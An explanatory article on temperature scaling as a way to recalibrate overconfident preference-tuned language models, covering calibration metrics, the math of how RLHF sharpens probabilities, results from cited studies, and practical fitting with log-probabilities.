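# Temperature scaling for recalibrating preference-tuned language models

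## Confidence, calibration and temperature in language models

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting a trained model's confidence without retraining it. At each step, a language model assigns a raw score to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Temperature scaling divides these scores by the same positive number before they become probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its top-scoring choice and a number below 1 raises it, but the top-scoring choice stays the same.

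Temperature scaling is useful for language models because the versions most people use have been trained further on human preferences, and these tend to be more confident than their accuracy warrants. The simplest remedy is to fit one temperature on questions with known answers. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) instead train a small network to predict a temperature for a whole task from its unlabelled questions. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for every token.

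### From scores to a confidence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: a raw score, which can be any real number, with higher scores for likelier tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

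The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. An option whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as likely.

Much of the work on confidence uses multiple-choice questions because a single token can give the answer. The prompt lists the options with letters and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model has to see the options before answering. Without them, one correct answer can take many forms ("Washington", or "George Washington, the first US president"), and the probability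 is split among them.

Even when a prompt lists lettered options, a model gives some probability to tokens that are not options. Suppose it gives A 0.45, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05, and leaves 0.25 for the rest of the vocabulary. Xie and colleagues take the softmax over the option letters only, which is equivalent to dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.75. A then gets 0.60, and this top value is the model's confidence in its answer. Shen and colleagues define confidence over the whole vocabulary, so the same model would have a confidence of 0.45. Because two papers can give different confidences for the same model on the same question, comparing their numbers requires checking which definition each uses.

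The term "confidence" also refers to other quantities. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) scores the full text of each option, applies a softmax to those scores and takes the highest value. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) has models write a number between 0 and 1. That number is part of the model's text and need not match the model's underlying probabilities.

### Calibration and how to measure it

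A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. If it gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A model is overconfident when its accuracy falls short of its confidence, and underconfident when its accuracy exceeds it. Calibration belongs to a collection of answers. A single answer at 0.8 is right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the wrong number.

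Nobody can check the condition exactly on finite data, since hardly any two answers share precisely the same confidence. The usual way round this is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The following table gives a worked example with 200 invented answers to four-option questions, grouped into three bins.

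| Confidence bin (invented data) | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 60 | 0.65 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| **ECE** | | | | | | **0.115** |

This model is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals average confidence minus overall accuracy (0.750 − 0.635 = 0.115). Most of that error comes from the top bin, which holds half the answers. When a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, this difference can be zero even though ECE is not.

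However, ECE does not measure how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones. A model that assigned a confidence of 0.635 to every one of these answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling them apart.

Studies also differ in how they bin predictions and which ones they count. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues use 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, and count only the top answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, count every option, so a four-option question contributes four probabilities. These average exactly 0.25, and exactly one option in four is correct, so if the top-ranked options get too much probability overall, the lower-ranked ones must get too little. An ECE computed on every option isn't comparable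 with one computed on top answers alone.

Two further scores measure both calibration and how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An answer given a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigns 0.5 on questions with two options scores 0.25.

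Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over all examples. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.001, the loss for that example is 6.9, and the loss has no upper limit. In expectation, NLL is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which helps explain why it is the usual loss for fitting a temperature.

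### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling replaces softmax(z) with softmax(z/T), where z is the list of logits and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As T grows, the options approach equal probability, and as T shrinks towards zero, the probability of the leading option approaches 1. Some papers instead multiply the logits by the inverse temperature β = 1/T, so T = 2 and β = 0.5 are the same setting.

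In this example, a question's options A, B, C and D have logits 3, 2, 1 and 0 (again, invented numbers). The last two columns give the question's NLL if A is correct and if B is correct, respectively.

| T | A | B | C | D | NLL if A is correct | NLL if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
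| 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0.79 | 1.29 |

Sharpening helps when the model is right and hurts a good deal when it is wrong, so the best temperature for a set of questions depends on how often the model's confident answers are correct.

A ranks first in every row. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, and the softmax preserves that order, so the model's first choice and its accuracy are the same at any temperature. This makes temperature scaling attractive for improving a finished model's probabilities without risking its performance, but it also means that no temperature can correct a wrong answer.

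Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes which option is on top, whatever the logits. A linear correction here multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers. The result allows for adding the same constant to every logit, which does not change the softmax output. A more flexible correction that keeps every top answer therefore has to be nonlinear, for example by letting the temperature depend on the input.

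Often a user can see a model's probabilities but not its logits. That turns out not to matter. The logarithm of each probability is its logit minus a constant, and the constant is the same for all the options, so dividing log-probabilities by T gives the same result as dividing logits. In terms of the probabilities themselves, the recipe is to raise each one to the power β and rescale so that they sum to 1:

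$$p_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_k^{\beta}}{p_1^{\beta} + \dots + p_K^{\beta}}$$

For T = 2, this means taking square roots. The square roots of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 are about 0.802, 0.487, 0.295 and 0.179, and dividing each by their sum gives the bottom row of the table. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), a study of commercial chat models, defines temperature scaling in this form but uses "temperature" for β, so a fitted value below 1 in that paper flattens the distribution.

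### Where the method came from

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who published a paper on models for yes-or-no outcomes in 1958. Cox estimated the multiplier β from a set of forecasts and their actual outcomes, then tested whether it differed from 1. An estimate below 1 meant that the forecasts varied too much, which is now called overconfidence, and an estimate above 1 meant that they varied too little.

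Medical researchers still use versions of this test, usually with an added intercept that shifts all the forecasts up or down. According to the documentation of calzone, a software package for measuring calibration, a model can be overconfident at low and high probabilities and underconfident in between, yet still have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Temperature scaling has the same weakness because it scales all the logits by the same factor.

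Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to modern neural networks and popularised it as a calibration method. They said they knew of no earlier use of it for calibrating probabilistic models, and presented it as the simplest extension of Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and an offset to the scores of a two-class model. On a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, a single temperature cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, the general linear correction, has about ten thousand parameters in that case and raised ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the small set of examples used to tune it. Their networks classified images and documents, so the results are encouraging for language models but leave much about them uncertain.

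### Rescoring an answer and sampling text

Many people know temperature as a setting that makes a chatbot's writing more or less varied. Recalibration uses the same formula for a different purpose, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

In recalibration, the model's top-ranked answer, A, stays the same, and the temperature changes only its probability, say from 0.644 to 0.455. In sampling, a program draws the next token at random from the tempered probabilities, so the temperature changes what the model writes, and accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. If A is correct in the example above, sampled answers are right about 64% of the time at T = 1 and about 46% at T = 2. One can sample at one temperature and compute confidence at another, and there is no particular reason for the two temperatures to match.

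Sampling temperature doesn't reliably control variety in longer texts. For a single prediction, a higher temperature always means more entropy (a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are). But a language model applies the temperature separately at each token, and Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which lowering it increases the entropy of the whole sequence. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin toss, but after a 0 it is almost certain to be another 0. Lowering the temperature makes a first token of 1 more likely, so the second token is more often close to a coin toss. As T falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the entropy of the sequence rises from about 1.053 to 1.067 (in natural-log units). Whether such effects are large in real language models is an open question.

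A high sampling temperature also does not make a model sound less certain. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models at the maximum temperature were still more likely to use phrases that express certainty than phrases that express doubt. From here on, unless otherwise noted, "temperature" means the rescoring kind, which is used to get a calibrated probability for an answer the model has already chosen.

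### Base models and preference-tuned models

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers usually then train the model on example instructions with good responses (instruction tuning), and after that on preferences (preference tuning). In preference tuning, people or another AI system compare alternative answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these comparisons, and then uses its scores to train the first model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs of answers directly, without a reward model.

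A released "chat" or "instruct" model has usually been through both kinds of tuning, so comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect. Together, they mostly make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a higher ECE after tuning in all six pairs of models they tested, though *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which used a rougher measure of confidence, found a lower ECE in three of eight pairs.

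## Why one temperature undoes part of the overconfidence from preference tuning

A preference-tuned model can be badly overconfident and still rank its options sensibly. In that case, a single temperature may correct most of the overconfidence. In an early test in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy for a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and its calibration looked very poor. Dividing the logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three different sets of questions.

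If RLHF had distorted the probabilities differently on each task, a single shared temperature would probably not have repaired all of them. Kadavath and colleagues also pointed to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature. Both findings suggest that RLHF had mostly sharpened preferences that the base model already had. However, they described their temperature test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning (RL) might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can remedy.

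OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) documented the same decline in a commercial model, GPT-4, which was less well calibrated after RLHF than before it. Both results come from models that are now several generations old. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran a newer test on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, classing Vicuna as an RLHF model and the other three as DPO models. For each model, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on a validation set, then tested it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. They compared this with their own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the correct answers to 3,000 such questions.

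| Model | ECE after preference tuning | ECE with one temperature | ECE with calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

A single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error. Fine-tuning removed more, and it also raised accuracy by one to four percentage points, which a temperature can't do. But the table covers only the top answer. When Xiao and colleagues averaged the error over all four options, temperature scaling left less error than fine-tuning on every model (for Mistral-7B, 0.040 against 0.071).

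These four models are probably worse calibrated than average, because Xiao and colleagues picked them for their notably poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests. They are also small next to the leading models of 2026, so the improvement may be a different size in those. Still, the experiment shows that a single temperature can remove about half of the calibration error and leave the rest. The reason is how preference tuning changes a model's probabilities.

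### How preference tuning sharpens a model

Pretraining rewards a model for giving each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs, while RL rewards it for making high-scoring answers more probable, regardless of how common they were in the training text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names this change in objective as a plausible cause of mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output after RL.

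*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) considers the extreme case in which training maximises only the reward. If a single answer has the highest reward, the optimal model gives it a probability of 1. No temperature could recover the earlier probabilities from this model, because its output doesn't depend on them.

Developers guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt $x$, training maximises

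$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $y$ is a whole answer, $r$ is its reward and $b$ is the weight of the penalty. (Papers usually write β for this weight, which would clash with the inverse temperature.) The distribution that maximises this quantity is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)}$$

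where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $b \log Z(x) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. DPO starts from the same objective, so its ideal result has the same form.

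The next step is an inference from this standard formula and not a result of any paper named here. Raising the probabilities in $\pi^*$ to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them, as a temperature does, returns the reference model exactly when

$$r(x,y) = b\,(T-1)\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is any amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In other words, the reward has to rise in step with the log-probability that the reference model already gave each answer. Tuning then only exaggerates existing preferences, and one temperature reverses it. If the reward has this form, a smaller penalty weight $b$ calls for a higher temperature.

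This condition can arise naturally. In a standard reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If the raters' odds match the reference model's odds, the reward equals the reference model's log-probability plus a constant, as the condition requires. For $b = 1$, the formula for $\pi^*$ then gives tuned-model odds equal to the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds.

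Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and 75% of raters also prefer it. The tuned model multiplies these two odds, counting the same preference twice, so its odds are 9 to 1 and it gives the first answer a probability of 90%. Sampling at T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which returns them to 3 to 1 and the probability to 75%.

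*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes this double counting as a bias built into RLHF. At $b = 1$, the tuned model matches the reward model's preference between two answers only if the reference model rated them equally likely, which practically never happens with real reference models. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance does not remove the bias. In the most extreme case, called preference collapse, the tuned model gives almost no probability to the less preferred answer. A perfectly accurate reward model would therefore not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

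Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse extends to multiple-choice questions, so that a model that has learned to favour one response heavily also puts nearly all its probability on one option letter, right or wrong. This does not follow automatically, because a preference between two written responses need not affect how a model chooses among letters. Their calibration plots fit the account, but overconfidence from another source could produce similar plots, so the account is plausible but not established.

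The derivation also describes an ideal case. In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, and the reference model is often an instruction-tuned model that may itself be poorly calibrated. The formula also applies to whole answers rather than individual tokens, and the two are the same only when an answer is one token long, such as an option letter. For longer answers, dividing the logits at every token by the temperature generally gives a different distribution from the formula's.

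### What a temperature leaves in place

Most rewards will not track the reference model this closely. The next table uses the same two-answer example, with $b = 1$ and a reference model that gives the first answer a probability of 75%, and varies only the share of raters who prefer that answer.

| Raters who prefer the first answer | Tuned model's probability for it | The same at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
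| 75% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 10% | 25% | 37% |

When raters are evenly split, tuning doesn't change the probabilities, so a temperature of 2 lowers the first answer's probability below its original value. When 90% of raters favour the second answer, tuning makes the model prefer that answer too. A temperature of 2 then raises the first answer's probability to 37%, and a very high temperature would raise it close to 50%, but no temperature can make the first answer more likely than the second again.

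The same point holds for any number of answers. Split the reward into a part that follows the reference model and a remainder:

$$r(x,y) = a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + s(x,y) + c(x)$$

Setting $T = 1 + a/b$ cancels the first part and leaves the reference model's log-probabilities plus $s(x,y)/(a+b)$, up to a constant. The remainder contributed $s(x,y)/b$ before scaling, so the temperature shrinks it but doesn't remove it. Wherever the remainder was large enough to change the order of two answers, scaling keeps the new order.

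Some of that remainder is what developers want. If the raters in the last row of the table were right, the reversal is an improvement, and undoing it would make the model worse. But a reward can also favour traits that have little to do with being right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a confident tone. If confident answers from the base model also tend to be correct, the reward model will learn to score confident-sounding answers higher, and RL will reinforce the tone itself.

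Calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy over a set of questions, so the temperature doesn't have to restore the reference model. If tuning has demoted the right answer on some questions, the model has lost accuracy, and a higher temperature can lower its confidence to match. A single temperature works less well when the remainder differs from one kind of question to another. Suppose a model is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions, and gives both a confidence of 0.9. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70%. A temperature that lowers every confidence to 0.7 brings the overall ECE to zero, but the model becomes underconfident about history and remains overconfident about chemistry. This is one reason a temperature fitted on some tasks can fail on others.

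RL on problems with checkable answers departs further from pure sharpening, because the reward depends on whether a solution is correct, not on how likely the reference model was to produce it. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof that a correct solution gains probability in proportion to the probability it had before. A solution that started at 10% gains ten times as much as one that started at 1%, so the ratio between them stays ten to one. A temperature above 1 would shrink that ratio, so it would not restore the old distribution.

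A second result in the same paper is closer to ordinary sharpening, because correct solutions that were likely at the start are more likely to gain any probability. Both results concern whole written solutions, so they don't show how confident such a model will be in a single answer letter. But they suggest that the success of T = 2.5 on an RLHF model from 2022 is weak evidence about models that have had a lot of this other training.

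### Tests against a known distribution

A question with one right answer provides little evidence about whether a model's probabilities for the other answers make sense. Some researchers therefore give models tasks whose correct output is a probability distribution, so they can check every probability.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told the model the probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from the stated values. Temperature scaling brought them closer.

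A coin flip is a favourable case for a single temperature. With only two outcomes, scaling works perfectly if the model's log-odds are always the same multiple of the true log-odds. It would fail for a model with a fixed bias towards heads, because the model would still favour heads for a prompt that specifies a fair coin, and no finite temperature makes unequal odds even.

The researchers then asked models to answer survey questions as a member of a particular group, such as Democrats or the people of a given country, and compared the models' probabilities with the group's real answers. The two measures of error below are ECE and total variation, which is the share of probability that would have to move between options for the two distributions to match.

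| Model | ECE before | ECE after scaling | Total variation before | Total variation after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Meister and colleagues chose each temperature by comparing the model's probabilities with the true survey answers, which no user would have. They did this separately for each dataset and each way of describing the group to the model. The results for the two GPT models are therefore close to the best that one temperature per setting can achieve.

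Even after scaling, GPT-4 has a good ECE of 0.07 but still puts more than a quarter of its probability on the wrong options on an average question. ECE pools many questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas total variation counts the errors on each question. Scaling brought the overall level of confidence about right without correcting which answers received it. GPT-4's total variation was lower, at 0.229, when the researchers asked it to write down the percentages, so the model had information about these groups that its rescaled probabilities did not reflect.

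The Llama-3-70B figures are poor evidence of what temperature scaling can do for that model, because they more likely reflect a problem with the search or the scoring than a failure of the method. A very high temperature makes all options nearly equally probable, and equal probabilities would have scored 0.363, well below Llama's 0.469. On one of the three datasets, scaling raised the model's total variation from 0.455 to 0.491, although a temperature of 1 would have left it unchanged. A search that found the best temperature would have avoided both results.

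In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of temperature on newer models. They asked twelve models, most of them instruction-tuned, for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. They drew 1,000 answers to each of 36 prompts at each of seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. They checked how many answers were valid numbers and how closely the valid ones followed the distribution.

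No temperature gave the twelve models both low error and mostly valid answers. For Qwen3-14B, the typical error fell from 0.246 at T = 1 to 0.209 at T = 3, measured as a share of the range that holds the middle 90% of the target distribution. But at T = 3 none of the twelve models gave valid numbers more than 30% of the time, and at T = 5 almost no answers were valid. Two versions of Qwen3-14B that the researchers fine-tuned on similar tasks had errors of 0.097 and 0.116 at T = 1, and almost all their answers were valid.

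Baldelli and colleagues then gave temperature scaling an unrealistic advantage by picking the temperature with the lowest error for each prompt, regardless of how many answers were valid. The original models still did worse than both fine-tuned versions in ten of twelve cases. The exceptions were the smallest Qwen and Gemma models.

This is again because changing the temperature preserves the model's ranking of tokens. If the model ranks a suitable number too low, raising the temperature makes that number more likely, but it also makes other low-ranked tokens more likely, including many that are not numbers.

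This experiment is about sampling text, so only part of it applies to recalibration. When a researcher takes the softmax over four option letters, invalid tokens are excluded and a high temperature can't produce nonsense. Temperature still can't change the order of the options' probabilities. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Baldelli and colleagues did not test the pretrained-only versions of the same models. Some of the mismatch may already have been present after pretraining.

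### Whether calibration has to cost accuracy

Temperature scaling never changes accuracy, but Xiao and colleagues argue that some models can't reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy that a language model can reach while its ECE is exactly zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", which means that some change to it could bring its ECE to zero without lowering its accuracy. A model above it is "non-calibratable" and can reach zero ECE only by losing some accuracy.

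In their account, preference-tuned models usually remain calibratable, and further training for accuracy takes them past this threshold. Their main example is a second fine-tuning method, which trains on the text of the questions as well as the answers. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu from 62% to 83%. The model's ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 under the gentler method, even though the second method explicitly penalized miscalibration.

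Below the threshold, the theory guarantees little about how well a single temperature will work, because a model counts as "calibratable" if any change to its weights could calibrate it, and a temperature is a very restricted change. Xiao and colleagues place all four of their preference-tuned models below the threshold, and the best single temperatures still left ECEs of 0.060 to 0.113.

If a model's accuracy is above the threshold, temperature scaling cannot calibrate it perfectly. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as dividing the final layer's weights and any biases by T, so the scaled model is itself a language model with the same accuracy. If its ECE were zero, it would be a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy above the threshold, which contradicts the definition of the threshold as the maximum accuracy such a model can have. A temperature could still reduce the calibration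 error.

The threshold itself is the weak point, because an ECE of zero is possible at almost any level of accuracy. For any model, we can group questions by the letter it picks. If the correct answer is A for 80% of the questions where it picks A, B for 10%, C for 6% and D for 4%, we can replace its probabilities on all of those questions with these four numbers. Once we do the same for the other letters, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and accuracy stays the same as long as each picked letter is the most common correct answer in its group.

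Any threshold must come from what a language model can learn in practice, since arithmetic alone doesn't impose one. Xiao and colleagues did not measure such a threshold, and they list finding it for a given architecture as an open question. The higher ECE of their more accurate models could reflect a real limit or ordinary overconfidence after intensive training on 3,000 questions. Fitting a temperature to those models could test this with little compute. The published comparison applies temperature scaling only to the original preference-tuned models, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining error, between 0.047 and 0.099, a single temperature could remove.

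## How to fit and check a single temperature

To fit a single temperature, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, then searches for the value that makes the model's probabilities best match those answers. Guo and colleagues' search took about ten steps of a standard optimiser and finished in a fraction of a second. Most of the work is in choosing the data and testing the result.

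### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt and the options to score. New instructions, different worked examples or a different order of options can all change the logits, and with them the best temperature. Many vocabularies also have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it, so the program has to read the one the model would actually produce after "Answer:".
2. Run the model once on every question in the calibration set. These should be labelled questions of the kind the model will face in use, and they should not come from its training data. Store the logit or log-probability of each option, along with the correct answer.
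3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average NLL on the stored numbers. The model doesn't need to run again.
4. Freeze that temperature, and record the model version and prompt that go with it.
5. Apply it to a separate set of labelled questions and compare the results with those at T = 1.

The choice of options in step 1 matters because a temperature above 1 raises the share of every unlikely token in the softmax, including irrelevant ones. Suppose one option has nearly all the probability, and 100,000 other tokens each have a logit 15 lower (invented numbers). At T = 1, those tokens together have about 3% of the probability. At T = 2.5, the gap shrinks from 15 to 6, and they have more than 99%. Taking the softmax over only the option letters avoids this. For the same reason, a temperature fitted on the letters alone will not suit confidences computed over the whole vocabulary.

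Step 5 needs separate data because a fitted temperature always looks a little better on the data it was fitted to. With one parameter and a large dataset, the difference is small. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) used the loss after temperature scaling to decide when to stop training a model. In its tests on datasets with at least 10,000 examples, fitting and scoring the temperature on the same data worked as well as using separate data. With only a few dozen questions, you can't assume the difference will be small.

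Guo and colleagues also assume that the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution. A good test result therefore supports using the temperature on similar questions, but not on a different task.

### When log-probabilities are incomplete or missing

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits. Access to a hosted model's logits depends on the provider and often on the model.

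Access to log-probabilities can be uneven, as OpenAI's service shows. In September 2026, its developer reference page *Create a model response* lists the log-probabilities of each token the model writes and of the most likely alternatives as an optional output. In a discussion on the company's forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for the top 20 log-probabilities worked with GPT-4.1 nano.

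The GPT-5 series seems to be more restrictive. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, active in March 2026, a user quoted these models' error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". These are users' reports, and OpenAI can change its rules at any time, so it is worth sending a test request to the exact model before planning a study around it. The same applies to other providers.

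A top-20 list is enough if it contains every option letter, because the softmax over the letters does not use any other token. If a letter is absent, its probability is unknown but can't be higher than the lowest on the list. This limit gives a range for the model's confidence, which widens as the temperature rises.

For example, suppose the list shows A at 0.90 and B at 0.06, omits C and D, and ends with a token at 0.0001. C and D can then have at most 0.0001 each. At T = 1 the missing values hardly matter, because A's share of the four options is between 0.937 and 0.938. At T = 3 the calculation uses cube roots, and the cube root of 0.0001 is about 0.046, so A's share could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.71.

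When the missing letter is the correct answer, the lowest log-probability on the list is a sensible substitute for its value. An arbitrary, extremely low value such as −90 is a poor choice because that one question then adds roughly 90 × β to the total loss and can push the fitted temperature far too high. A report on the results should give the number of questions with missing letters.

Without log-probabilities, a researcher can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate, in steps of 0.05. If all twenty answers are A, the estimated probabilities are 1 for A and 0 for the rest, and no temperature changes them, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. Adding a small count to each option before computing the probabilities can fix this. With half a count added to each of four options, A's estimate becomes 20.5/22, or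 about 0.93, which a temperature can adjust.

Samples drawn at a temperature other than 1 estimate probabilities that the service has already rescaled. Some services also use a setting called top_p to limit sampling to the most likely tokens. The user who quoted the GPT-5 error believed that earlier models in the series had a fixed top_p of 0.98, which would remove some unlikely options from the samples.

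### Why the best temperature is easy to find

Take one question whose options have logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and let $y$ be the correct option. At inverse temperature β, the loss on that question is

$$\ell(\beta) = \log\left(e^{\beta z_1} + \dots + e^{\beta z_K}\right) - \beta z_y$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to β is the average logit, weighted by the tempered probabilities, minus the logit of the correct option. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in β. Averaging over questions keeps it convex, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum.

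Mattei and Loureiro rewrite the slope of the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ in a form that is easier to interpret:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\bigl(\text{observed NLL} - \text{expected NLL}\bigr)$$

The observed NLL is the model's average loss on the real answers. The expected NLL is the average loss it would have if the correct answers were drawn at random from its own tempered probabilities. For an overconfident model, the observed NLL is higher than the expected NLL. The slope of the loss with respect to β is then positive, so lowering β (raising the temperature) reduces the loss. At the best temperature, the observed and expected NLL are equal.

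With unlimited data, minimising NLL would pick the tempered model closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence. Fitting a temperature this way can help even when the model was trained with the same loss, as is often the case. Mattei and Loureiro suggest this is because a large network can overfit its training data, while a single number is unlikely to. Preference-tuned models have a simpler reason to benefit, since preference tuning optimised a different objective. Other losses are also possible, such as the one Xie and colleagues use, whose target is equal probabilities when the model is wrong.

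Many search methods work on a problem this simple. Guo and colleagues' original code uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates curvature from successive slopes. The Python library scikit-learn uses Brent's method, which combines narrowing an interval with fitting a curve. *Rethinking Early Stopping* uses bisection, which checks the slope at the middle of an interval and keeps the half that contains the minimum. It searches for log β between −16 and 16, and 30 halvings narrow that range to a width of about 0.00000003.

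The loss is convex in β but not in T, because it levels off towards its value for equal probabilities as T grows. It still has only one minimum, but a method that assumes convexity should use β or log β.

Software can fit the temperature badly. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compared three implementations of temperature scaling in 1,365 tests on tabular data. Two of them lowered the average NLL on new data, by 0.012 and 0.015. Guo and colleagues' implementation raised it by 0.028 because its search did not converge properly. Guo and colleagues fixed the fault after Berta and colleagues reported it.

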